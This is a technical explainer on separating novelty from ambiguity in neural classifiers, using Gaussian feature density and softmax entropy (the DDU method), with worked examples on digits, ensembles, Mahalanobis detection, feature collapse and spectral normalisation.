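# Gaussian feature density and softmax entropy as separate measures of novelty and ambiguity in neural classifiers

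## What is the difference between an ambiguous input and a novel one?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A digit classifier has ten classes, the numerals 0 to 9, and learns them from tens of thousands of labelled pictures of handwriting. A hasty numeral with its top loop not quite closed could be a 4 or a 9. It is ambiguous because the training pictures include many of the same shape, some labelled 4 and others labelled 9. A picture of a shoe is novel because no training picture resembles it, and none of the ten classes is correct.

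The two pictures call for different responses. For the ambiguous numeral, a system that reads postcodes could report both candidates, check the rest of the address, or ask the sender. Adding another million digits to the training set would not help, because the same shape would still appear under both labels. For the shoe, the system should give no digit and alert someone, who can find out how the shoe got there and, if more are on the way, collect pictures of shoes and retrain the system. Jain and Bates (2025) make the same distinction in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, where they call for richer data about each case when inputs are ambiguous and more training data of the relevant kind when they are novel.

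Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) acknowledge in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when a system must answer immediately. The distinction between ambiguity and novelty becomes relevant when the system can decline to answer, wait, or get more information.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call the uncertainty about the numeral aleatoric ("relating to chance") and the uncertainty about the shoe epistemic ("relating to knowledge"). Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. No one can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, however many tosses they have watched. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but they can look it up in a dictionary.

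Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) define both quantities for a single input in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which introduced the method of the same name (DDU). Epistemic uncertainty is high for a previously unseen input and falls once the network is retrained with that input in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when repeated labelling of the same input would produce different labels, and more data do not lower it. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only in-distribution, for inputs from the same source as the training data. The probability of a label given an input equals their joint probability divided by the probability of the input. If the source produces only handwritten digits, this is zero divided by zero for an image of a shoe, so the shoe's ambiguity between 4 and 9 has no correct value.

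Both definitions are slightly imprecise. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the description of the input stays fixed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two uncertainties jointly, notes that measuring more about each case can reduce it in practice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one measurement but can be separated using two. Similarly, a record of the pen's movements would probably resolve many handwritten digits that could be either a 4 or a 9.

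*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young imagines a world with two places. At the first, labels are fair coin flips. At the second, one hidden bit fixes every label. All the training data come from the first place, but the task is to predict a label at the second. The uncertainty there is one bit, and it is entirely due to ignorance, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. No amount of data from the first place reduces this uncertainty, while a single observation from the second removes it. The digit classifier is in much the same position when shown a shoe, since a larger collection of digits contains nothing about shoes. "Reducible with more data" therefore has to mean more data *like the novel input*, and novelty is best understood as a lack of similar training examples.

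The term "epistemic uncertainty" also refers to several different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists density-based, information-based and variance-based versions, and warns against treating them as the same. The warning applies to DDU, which uses a density where the older theory uses an information measure.

### From a picture to an entropy

All but the last layer of a neural classifier turn a picture into a vector of numbers, called its features. The last layer turns the features into one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, equal scores give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a lead of about 4.6 for one class gives 0.99 and 0.01.

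The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly they spread over the classes:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Softmax entropy is computed from the output of a single network by summing −p log₂ p over the class probabilities p. For two classes with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits. Ten equally likely digits give 3.32 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, where 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

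Softmax entropy should track ambiguity because classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a shape is labelled 4 half the time and 9 the other half, the average loss is smallest when the network outputs 0.5 for each. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, state that cross-entropy is strictly proper, meaning that with unlimited data only the true label probabilities minimise it. Training on a finite set doesn't guarantee that result, but it does push the network's outputs toward those probabilities.

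The guarantee covers only inputs that the data source actually produces. Zhan and colleagues restrict their analysis to this region because everything outside it has zero weight in the average. A shoe lies outside the region, so the training loss does not depend on the network's output for it, and that output is determined by how the learned weights happen to extrapolate.

### What several networks can reveal

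If a network's answer on a shoe is an accident of training, training again should produce a different answer. To build a deep ensemble, which uses this variation, engineers train several networks with the same architecture on the same data and average their predictions. They change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The networks should agree when the data determine the answer but may disagree when they don't, so disagreement signals novelty.

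The standard bookkeeping splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

predictive entropy = mutual information + expected entropy

Expected entropy is the average of the members' own softmax entropies, and stands for ambiguity. Mutual information is the remainder. It measures how much the doubt about the label would shrink, on average, for someone who learned which member's weights were the right ones, and it stands for novelty. Here is the sum for two networks choosing between 4 and 9, in bits:

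| Output of network A | Output of network B | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The second row shows the sloppy numeral. Both networks output 50/50, so all of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. The third row shows a possible result for a shoe, with each network nearly certain of a different class. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both rows, so predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish them.

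The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The two networks favour different digits, but each spreads its probability widely, so the formula counts most of the total as ambiguity. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of the field, report the known criticism that mutual information stays low when members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a reassessment of uncertainty methods for language-model agents, concludes that no exact split is possible. It cites results in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data, about as well as estimators of epistemic uncertainty did. The epistemic estimators also predicted noise among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones.

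There is also some dispute about what ensemble disagreement measures. Jain and Bates found that randomness in training, rather than in which data were collected, accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments, which they take to be why ensembles work. Young proved that when models fit their training data exactly, the disagreement is initialisation noise. A training parameter sets its scale, and it can be far too large or far too small. The two results are less at odds than they seem, because Jain and Bates's theory assumes that enough data would identify the right model, while Young's examples are built so that the training data never can. A shoe given to a digit classifier seems to me closer to Young's case.

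Ensembles have a strong record in practice, and Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard. The main drawback is that an ensemble of five, the common size, needs five times the training, memory and storage of one network.

### Why the entropy of one network is unreliable on novel inputs

Softmax entropy is an unreliable measure of novelty for a large family of networks, even though using a single network would take much less compute. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a linear function within each region of its input space. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region, where each class score changes at a constant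 rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear function there, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, so the top probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by one constant, does not help, because the gap still grows without limit.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely, and pixel values cannot, so it does not directly cover a picture of a shoe, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Mukhoti and colleagues offer an argument more relevant to pictures, reasoning backwards from the success of ensembles. Their Proposition 5.2 concerns two inputs, here a shoe and a numeral, that have about the same predictive entropy, but the ensemble assigns higher mutual information to the shoe. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information and expected entropy, so if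 the totals match, the shoe must have lower expected entropy. Expected entropy is the average of the members' softmax entropies, so at least one member must give the shoe a lower softmax entropy than it gives the numeral.

Both networks in the table above show this, each with an entropy of 0.08 bits on the shoe and 1 bit on the numeral. Judging by either network alone, one would conclude that the shoe was the clearer picture. In the formal version, the predictive entropies don't have to be equal. If they differ by at most ε and the mutual information differs by more than δ, then some ensemble members give the input with higher mutual information a softmax entropy that is lower by more than δ − ε. When ε is larger than δ, the result no longer guarantees that any member ranks the inputs the wrong way round.

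The proposition establishes that such members exist, but not how many there are, and it applies only where disagreement identifies the novel input. Mukhoti and colleagues note that not every architecture will behave this way. They therefore measured the size of the effect by training 30 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and testing them on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The distribution of softmax entropy varied considerably between networks, although all 30 had learned from the same data, so the result from any single network depends partly on chance. The published version, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the softmax entropy of an OOD input may be low, high or anything in between.

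Softmax entropy can still appear to detect novel inputs fairly well on standard tests. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the similar success of predictive entropy to the use of curated datasets, which contain few ambiguous images. High entropy on these datasets usually means that the input is novel. That inference fails when the test set includes ambiguous images, because they also produce high entropy.

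### AUROC and calibration error

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two measures that recur in the experiments on these scores. It measures how well a score separates two groups, and equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three digits have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and two shoes have 0.3 and 0.95. The shoe has the higher entropy in five of the six possible shoe-digit pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83, which papers often report as 83. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold, but anyone who deploys a method still has to choose one.

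Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its top class, matches its accuracy. To compute it, we group predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size. If a network is 90% confident on 100 pictures and gets 80 right, the gap is 10 points. If it is 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all 200 is 5 points. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that good calibration on familiar inputs does not carry over to shifted ones. For example, a network with a very low ECE on digits can still classify a shoe as a 7 with 99% confidence.

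### One network, one forward pass, two scores

DDU is meant to separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones as an ensemble does, but with roughly the computation of a single network. One forward pass of the image through the network produces both the features and the class probabilities. DDU measures ambiguity by the softmax entropy, and novelty by the density of the features under a set of Gaussians, one per class, fitted after training. This can work only if the network avoids feature collapse, in which it maps shoes, for example, onto the same features as digits.

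The density score comes first. If it is low, the input counts as novel, and neither the predicted class nor the entropy is reliable. If it is high, the entropy can separate clear inputs from ambiguous ones. The shoe should therefore have a low density score, whatever its entropy, while the half-closed numeral should have a high density score and a probability split roughly evenly between 4 and 9.

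## How does the method compute its two scores?

DDU starts with an ordinary classifier, trained on labelled pictures with cross-entropy loss. The main change is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Mukhoti and colleagues then fit the density score, which requires no further training and no examples of novel inputs. Fitting it doesn't change the network's weights or predictions.

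### Fitting one Gaussian per class

After training, every training picture goes through the network once more. This time a program records each picture's features, z, next to its label. For each class c, which has N_c of the N pictures, the program then computes a mean, a covariance matrix and a frequency:

μ_c = (1 / N_c) Σ z

S_c = (1 / (N_c − 1)) Σ (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ

π_c = N_c / N

Both sums run over the pictures of class c. The features of all the 4s, for example, form a cloud of points, and the mean is its centre. The covariance matrix describes the cloud's width in every direction and any tilt that arises when two features tend to rise together. The frequency is the share of training pictures that are 4s.

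This procedure is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). It needs only one pass through the data because each picture's label determines its Gaussian. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians to unlabelled data would require repeatedly guessing the assignments and refitting.

According to Mukhoti and colleagues, fitting takes on the order of ND² + CD³ operations for N pictures, D features and C classes. The first term is for computing the covariances and the second for inverting them. Scoring a new input takes about CD² operations, or 2.5 million for ten classes and 500 features, which is small compared with the computation needed to run a modern image network. In a test of labelling every pixel in a photograph, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 264 milliseconds per forward pass for DDU, 275 for the plain network and 876 for an ensemble of three.

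A class's Gaussian density can't be computed when the class has fewer training pictures than the network has features. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, has 500 training pictures per class, while Wide-ResNet-28-10, a large network common in these experiments, has 640 features. Five hundred points can vary in at most 499 directions around their mean. The class therefore has zero variance in at least 141 directions, so its covariance matrix doesn't have the inverse that the density formula requires.

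The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variances. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, an open-source version of the density score, adds one millionth by default. Fortuna, a library whose DDU code derives from the original implementation, lists candidates from zero to 0.1. The choice can change the score greatly. With a constant of one millionth, the standard deviation in a direction with no variance becomes 0.001, so an input 0.01 from the mean in that direction is ten standard deviations out, which lowers its log-density by 50.

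### Scoring a new input

A new picture goes through the network once. The density of its features is a sum over the classes:

q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y)

Here q(y) is the frequency of class y, and q(z|y) is the height of that class's Gaussian at z. The density score is log q(z). For a class with mean μ and covariance S, the logarithm of the Gaussian is

log q(z|y) = −½ [ (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) + log det S + D log 2π ]

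The first term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, where the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the class mean measured in that class's standard deviations. Moving two units away from the mean adds 4 if the class has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and 16 if it has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second term lowers the peak of a broad class, because the same total probability is spread over more space. The third term is the same for every input.

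Because q(z) is a sum, an input only has to be near one class to have a high density. Programs do the calculation in logarithms because the raw densities are too large or too small for a computer's standard number format. In one of Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments on digits, log-densities from an 18-layer network ranged from roughly −1,000 to 2,000. (A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive.) On the same pictures, log-densities from a much smaller network ranged from about −200 to 100. A log-density of −150 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the same network's log-densities for familiar pictures.

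The ambiguity score is the softmax entropy from the same forward pass, after temperature scaling. The temperature is a constant that divides the class scores. Engineers choose it using labelled pictures held out of training, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. A temperature of 2, for example, turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, and raises the entropy from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. Temperature scaling doesn't affect the density score, because that score uses features computed before the class scores.

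Mukhoti and colleagues classify an input as novel if its density is low, and use entropy to classify the rest as ambiguous or clear. Their published algorithm returns no ambiguity value for a novel input, consistent with their view that ambiguity has no meaning outside the training distribution.

### Setting the threshold

DDU sets its cut-off for low density using only familiar data. Mukhoti and colleagues treat an input as novel if its density is below the "99% quantile" of the training set. They must mean the density that 99% of training pictures exceed, because the term's literal meaning is the density that 99% fall below, and a cut-off there would reject nearly everything. With 50,000 training pictures, the cut-off would be the 500th-lowest log-density.

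This rule should raise a false alarm on about 1% of familiar inputs. The share of novel inputs it detects depends on where their features lie.

The 1% figure is optimistic because the network and the Gaussians were both fitted to the training pictures, so new pictures from the same source will tend to have somewhat lower densities. The problem is worst when a class has fewer training pictures than features. Those pictures don't vary at all in some directions of the feature space, but a new picture of the same class probably will, which can lower its density enormously. Using familiar pictures held out from training gives a more realistic threshold.

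Mukhoti and colleagues also suggest setting the entropy cut-off from the training set, but they don't name a quantile. Held-out pictures are again the safer choice, because training makes the network more confident about the pictures it learned from. The 1% rule also has no natural equivalent here. A postal service that handles a lot of hasty handwriting sees more ambiguous digits than a bank that reads printed forms, so the cut-off has to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is.

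The code printed in Mukhoti and colleagues' preprint has an error in one line. It stores the log-density in a variable called `epistemic_uncertainty`, then flags an input as out-of-distribution when that variable is at or above the threshold. Log-density is high for familiar inputs, so the code flags the digits and accepts the shoe. Reversing the comparison fixes this. Another fix is to negate the log-density, as pytorch-ood does, so that a high score means novelty.

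### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, the digits 4 and 9. The 4s have their mean at (0, 0) and the 9s at (6, 0). Both classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and are equally common.

At (0, 0), the centre of the 4s, the Mahalanobis distance to the 4s is zero, and the 9s are too far away to contribute. The log-density is log 0.5 − log 2π, or about −2.5. The half-closed numeral is at the midpoint, (3, 0), three standard deviations from both means. The two classes contribute equally, and the log-density is −log 2π − 9/2, or about −6.3. The shoe is at (0, 8), eight standard deviations from the nearest mean, so its log-density is −2.5 − 64/2, or about −34.5.

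For a single two-dimensional Gaussian, 99% of points lie within a squared distance of 9.2 from the mean. The two classes barely overlap, so the threshold is close to −2.5 − 9.2/2, or about −7.1.

In the ideal softmax layer for these two classes, the logit for 4 exceeds the logit for 9 by 18 − 6x, where x is the first feature. The second feature isn't in the formula because it doesn't help tell a 4 from a 9. The shoe differs from the most typical 4 only in the second feature, so the softmax layer gives both the same probabilities.

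| Features | Log-density | Softmax entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.5 | near 0 bits | clear |
| (3, 0) | −6.3 | 1 bit | ambiguous |
| (0, 8) | −34.5 | near 0 bits | novel |
| (3, 8) | −38.3 | 1 bit | novel |

The last row is another shoe, halfway between the two classes on the first feature. Its entropy is at the maximum, but the rule doesn't use it because the density is so low.

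All four verdicts are right, but the second is only narrowly so. If the means are 8 apart instead of 6, the midpoint is four standard deviations from each, and its log-density falls to −9.8. The threshold stays at about −7.1, so the rule classifies the ambiguous numeral as novel. The verdict changes when the means are about 6.5 apart. Mukhoti and colleagues criticise DUQ, an earlier single-network method, for the same mistake. DUQ scores an input by its closeness to the nearest class centre, so it treats an ambiguous input between two centres as far from both. DDU can make this mistake too if the classes are far enough apart.

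Ambiguous pictures in the training set reduce this risk. Suppose the means of the clear 4s and 9s are still 8 apart, but one in ten training pictures of each class is an ambiguous shape with features around the midpoint. These pictures pull each fitted mean inward by 0.4 and raise the variance along the first feature from 1 to 2.44. The log-density at the midpoint rises from −9.8 to −4.9, well above the threshold. DDU is therefore more likely to recognise ambiguity of a kind that was common in training than a rare borderline case between two tight classes.

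Real networks also have many more features. Log-density adds up small departures in every direction, so its normal range among familiar inputs widens as the number of features grows. With 640 independent features of equal variance, an input that is typical in every other direction can be about nine standard deviations off in one direction before it crosses the 99% threshold. Two class means could then be roughly 19 standard deviations apart before their midpoint counted as novel. This tolerance helps keep ambiguous numerals from being counted as novel, but it also lets through a novel input that is unusual in only one direction. The features of a trained network are far from independent, so the real tolerance depends on the network.

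### Why the Gaussians don't also measure ambiguity

The Gaussians could supply class probabilities as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given the features is that class's share of the total density:

q(y|z) = q(z|y) q(y) / q(z)

Using the entropy of these probabilities would make the softmax layer unnecessary at test time. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because the best Gaussians for measuring density are usually not the best for predicting labels, a problem they call objective mismatch.

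Their argument starts from an identity:

log q(y, z) = log q(y|z) + log q(z)

The first term on the right is high when the model gives high probability to the correct labels, and maximising its average produces calibrated predictions. The second is high when the model assigns high density to the observed features, which a novelty score requires. GDA maximises the average of the two terms' sum, which is the left-hand side. At that maximum, a small change to the Gaussians that improves one term must worsen the other at the same rate, unless both terms have levelled off there.

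Proposition 5.3 in the paper states that the GDA solution is the only mixture with one Gaussian per class that can maximise both terms, and even it doesn't necessarily do so. According to the proof, the two goals coincide when the classes form cleanly separated clusters. Ambiguous inputs prevent this separation because the same features appear under more than one label. The proposition doesn't show how much accuracy or calibration is lost, so that has to be measured in experiments.

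Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points from three two-dimensional Gaussians, one per class, with 4% label noise. They fitted three Gaussians to the points in three ways: to predict the labels as well as possible, to fit labels and features jointly as GDA does, and to fit the features alone. Lower losses are better:

| Aim of the fit | Loss on labels | Loss on density |
|---|---|---|
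| Labels given features | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Labels and features jointly (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Features alone | none | 4.707 |

GDA's density loss is within 0.05 of the best, while the Gaussians that best predict the labels have a density loss 0.59 above it. GDA's loss on the labels is about a fifth higher than the best. The difference comes from the shapes of the fitted Gaussians. Entropy is high over a wide region only if the Gaussians overlap there, which requires spreading them into places with few points. GDA keeps them tight, so the region of high entropy between classes is narrow. Mukhoti and colleagues mark one ambiguous point that has high entropy under the Gaussians that best predict the labels and almost none under GDA.

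The toy example was designed to show the conflict, so their comparison on CIFAR-10 is more informative. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks with spectral normalisation and classified the test images twice, once with the softmax layer and once with the Gaussians. Over 25 runs, accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.97% for the softmax and 95.88% for the Gaussians. Expected calibration error was 2.23 points for the softmax and 4.12 for the Gaussians. Networks without spectral normalisation gave almost identical figures, so the calibration gap has little to do with spectral normalisation.

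These calibration errors were measured before temperature scaling, which lowers the softmax's error to 0.85. Rescaling the Gaussians' probabilities in a similar way might close part of the gap. CIFAR-10 also contains few ambiguous pictures, so it is a weak test of how well either model measures ambiguity. Still, the softmax layer already exists, so even a modest advantage is reason enough to keep it. Mukhoti and colleagues also suggest that the mismatch may have held back an earlier method by Postels and colleagues (2020), which used one density estimator for both kinds of uncertainty. That method had an AUROC of only 0.74 at telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, although its features were also unconstrained.

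### What DDU took from the Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues had already fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced what is now known as the Mahalanobis detector.

Lee and colleagues started from an old connection between Gaussians and the softmax. If every class is Gaussian and all the classes share one covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel between any two classes, and the class probabilities are exactly a softmax of linear scores. The lead of 18 − 6x in the two-dimensional example comes from this cancellation. Lee and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, that a network ending in a softmax may have features that are roughly Gaussian within each class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports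 that they checked this assumption by classifying test pictures by Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax, with comparable or better results.

The detector has several more parts than DDU. At each of many layers, it finds the class mean closest to the input, using one covariance matrix for all classes. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the input closer to that mean, passes the altered picture through the network, and measures the distance again. This is meant to widen the gap between familiar and novel inputs, since familiar ones tend to move closer by more. The final score is a weighted sum of the scores from all the layers. *Igeood* (2022), which describes a later detector, explains that the weights come from a logistic regression trained on a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution examples.

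DDU drops the pixel changes, which require a backward pass through the network and another forward pass. It also uses a single layer, so it doesn't have to learn weights for combining layers and needs no out-of-distribution examples. Not needing those examples matters most in practice, because someone who installs a digit reader can't know in advance whether the novel inputs will be shoes, coffee stains or letters of another alphabet, and weights that suit one kind may not suit another.

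DDU also sums the densities of all the classes, while the Mahalanobis detector uses only the closest class. The effect is small. With ten equally common classes of the same shape, summing raises the score by at most log 10, or 2.3 units. In the two-dimensional example, it raises the midpoint's score from −7.0 to −6.3, making a borderline verdict slightly safer.

The remaining difference is that DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix. Suppose the 4s have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 9s have one of 2. A shared matrix averages the two variances, which gives both classes a standard deviation of about 1.5. An input 3 units from the mean of the 4s is then only two standard deviations away, instead of the six it would be using the 4s' own standard deviation. The drawback of separate matrices is that each must be estimated from the pictures of one class. In CIFAR-100, a shared matrix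 can use all 50,000 pictures, but each class has fewer pictures than there are features.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this choice by scoring the same pictures with a shared covariance and with separate ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, separate covariances raised the AUROC from 82.9 to 91.3 when the novel pictures came from CIFAR-100. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, they raised it from 68.9 to 83.1 when the novel pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The shared covariance was better only when the novel pictures were house numbers, by half a point for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and by five points for those trained on CIFAR-100. Separate covariances are therefore a sensible default. The test left out the Mahalanobis detector's pixel changes, extra layers and learned weights, so it does not show which of the two complete methods is better.

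Mukhoti and colleagues think that Lee and colleagues may have needed those extra parts because they did not constrain the features. Once features have collapsed, no Gaussian fitted to them can separate a shoe from the digit 4, whatever its covariance.

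## Why does the method constrain the network's features?

In the two-dimensional example, the shoe at (0, 8) had a low density score only because the network had kept the second feature, which is useless for classifying digits. The training loss does not reward keeping such a feature, and without it the shoe would have looked just like a typical 4.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this "feature collapse" in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced DUQ. In their example, the input has two coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, occasionally flipped at random, so the best classifier ignores the second.

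Suppose the input is (1, 1000). Its second coordinate is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. If the network's only feature is the first coordinate, this input has the same feature as (1, 0) and therefore the same density score. If the network keeps both coordinates, the second one lowers the log-density by 1000²/2, or 500,000.

Whether a detector should flag such an input depends on what the second coordinate measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that an extreme value matters if it is a patient's test result, but should be ignored if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels don't indicate which case applies, and forcing a network to represent irrelevant changes can make accurate classification harder.

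Networks do collapse features in practice. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained an unconstrained network on two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, and a point far from both clusters was mapped to the same place as one of them. Part of their explanation is that their training objective has a term that directly rewards collapse. That part doesn't apply to DDU, which trains with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy has no such term, but it doesn't penalise the collapse of novel inputs either.

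### The Two Moons demonstration

Two Moons is a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues generated 2,000 points and trained networks with four layers of 128 units. The DDU network had spectral normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its feature density was high on the crescents and low everywhere else. The softmax entropy of one network and the predictive entropy of an ensemble of three were high only along the boundary between the classes, so both methods were confident about points far from any data.

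Without residual connections, the feature density no longer followed the crescents. But Mukhoti and colleagues describe that network as having no inductive biases, so it apparently lacked spectral normalisation too. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two made the difference.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of spectral normalisation. Its method, SNGP, applies spectral normalisation and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Without spectral normalisation, a six-layer residual network trained on Two Moons mapped familiar and novel points close together, so residual connections alone were not enough to separate them in this case. Even with the Gaussian process, it stayed confident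 about some points far from the data. With spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer, the features improved, but the network was still overconfident. However, the evidence about the features is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully.

Keeping information is also easy on Two Moons, because the first layer expands two coordinates into 128 numbers, whereas an image classifier compresses thousands of pixel values into hundreds of features.

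### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A map f from inputs to features is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants, K_L and K_U, such that every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

K_L ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − y‖

The lower bound keeps the features sensitive to differences between inputs. If K_L is 0.1 and a shoe is 20 units from the nearest digit, their features must be at least 2 units apart. The upper bound keeps the features smooth. If a speck of dust changes a picture by half a unit, the picture's features can move by at most half of K_U. Without this limit, the features of a slightly smudged 4 could be far from those of other 4s, and it could count as novel.

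Smoothness alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a function that gives every input the same output satisfies any upper bound on how fast the output changes. DUQ, for example, uses a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that controls how fast the output changes with the input. On Two Moons, penalising only changes that were too fast gave much worse uncertainty than also penalising changes that were too slow. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this difference speculative, since a network could still collapse some directions under the two-sided penalty.

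Even a true lower bound would not guarantee a low density score for the shoe. A Gaussian also covers the space between the training points, so the shoe could be 2 units from every digit and still lie inside the cloud of 4s. Mukhoti and colleagues make the related point that collapse is only one possible cause when the densities of familiar and novel test inputs overlap, although a lack of overlap does show that none of those novel inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one.

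### The bounds for a residual network

A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers and x arrives unchanged through the shortcut. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant c, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of c. For two inputs x and y,

f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y))

The second bracket is at most c times as long as the first. If the two point in the same direction, their lengths add, and if they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. This gives

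(1 − c) ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) prove both bounds for c below 1 in *Invertible Residual Networks*. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) shows that the upper bound holds for any c. The lower bound is useful only when c is below 1. For example, if g(x) = −x, then c is 1 and the block outputs zero for every input. The shortcut is also essential, because g alone could be constant however small c is.

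When blocks follow one another, their factors multiply. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 12 residual blocks, which would give these bounds if every block kept the size of its input:

| c | Smallest factor over 12 blocks | Largest factor over 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

With c at 0.9, a shoe and a digit 20 units apart could have features only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ apart. The mapping would still be bi-Lipschitz, but the usual 32-bit numbers can't represent a difference that small between features of ordinary size.

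These are worst cases, since the smallest factor would require all 12 blocks to shrink the same difference as much as they can. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) notes that multiplying the constants of individual layers can give a very loose estimate of how much a network stretches distances. A smaller c would tighten the guarantee, but it would also limit how much each block can change its input, and the network learns to separate classes through those changes.

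### How spectral normalisation is computed

A layer's weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. ReLU units never increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a stack of such layers is at most the product of their spectral norms. Limiting each norm therefore limits c.

Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so programs estimate the largest one by power iteration. They take a vector v of length 1, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1. Each round turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If v starts halfway between the two axes, the estimate is 2.24 at first and 2.98 after one round, close to the true value of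 3.

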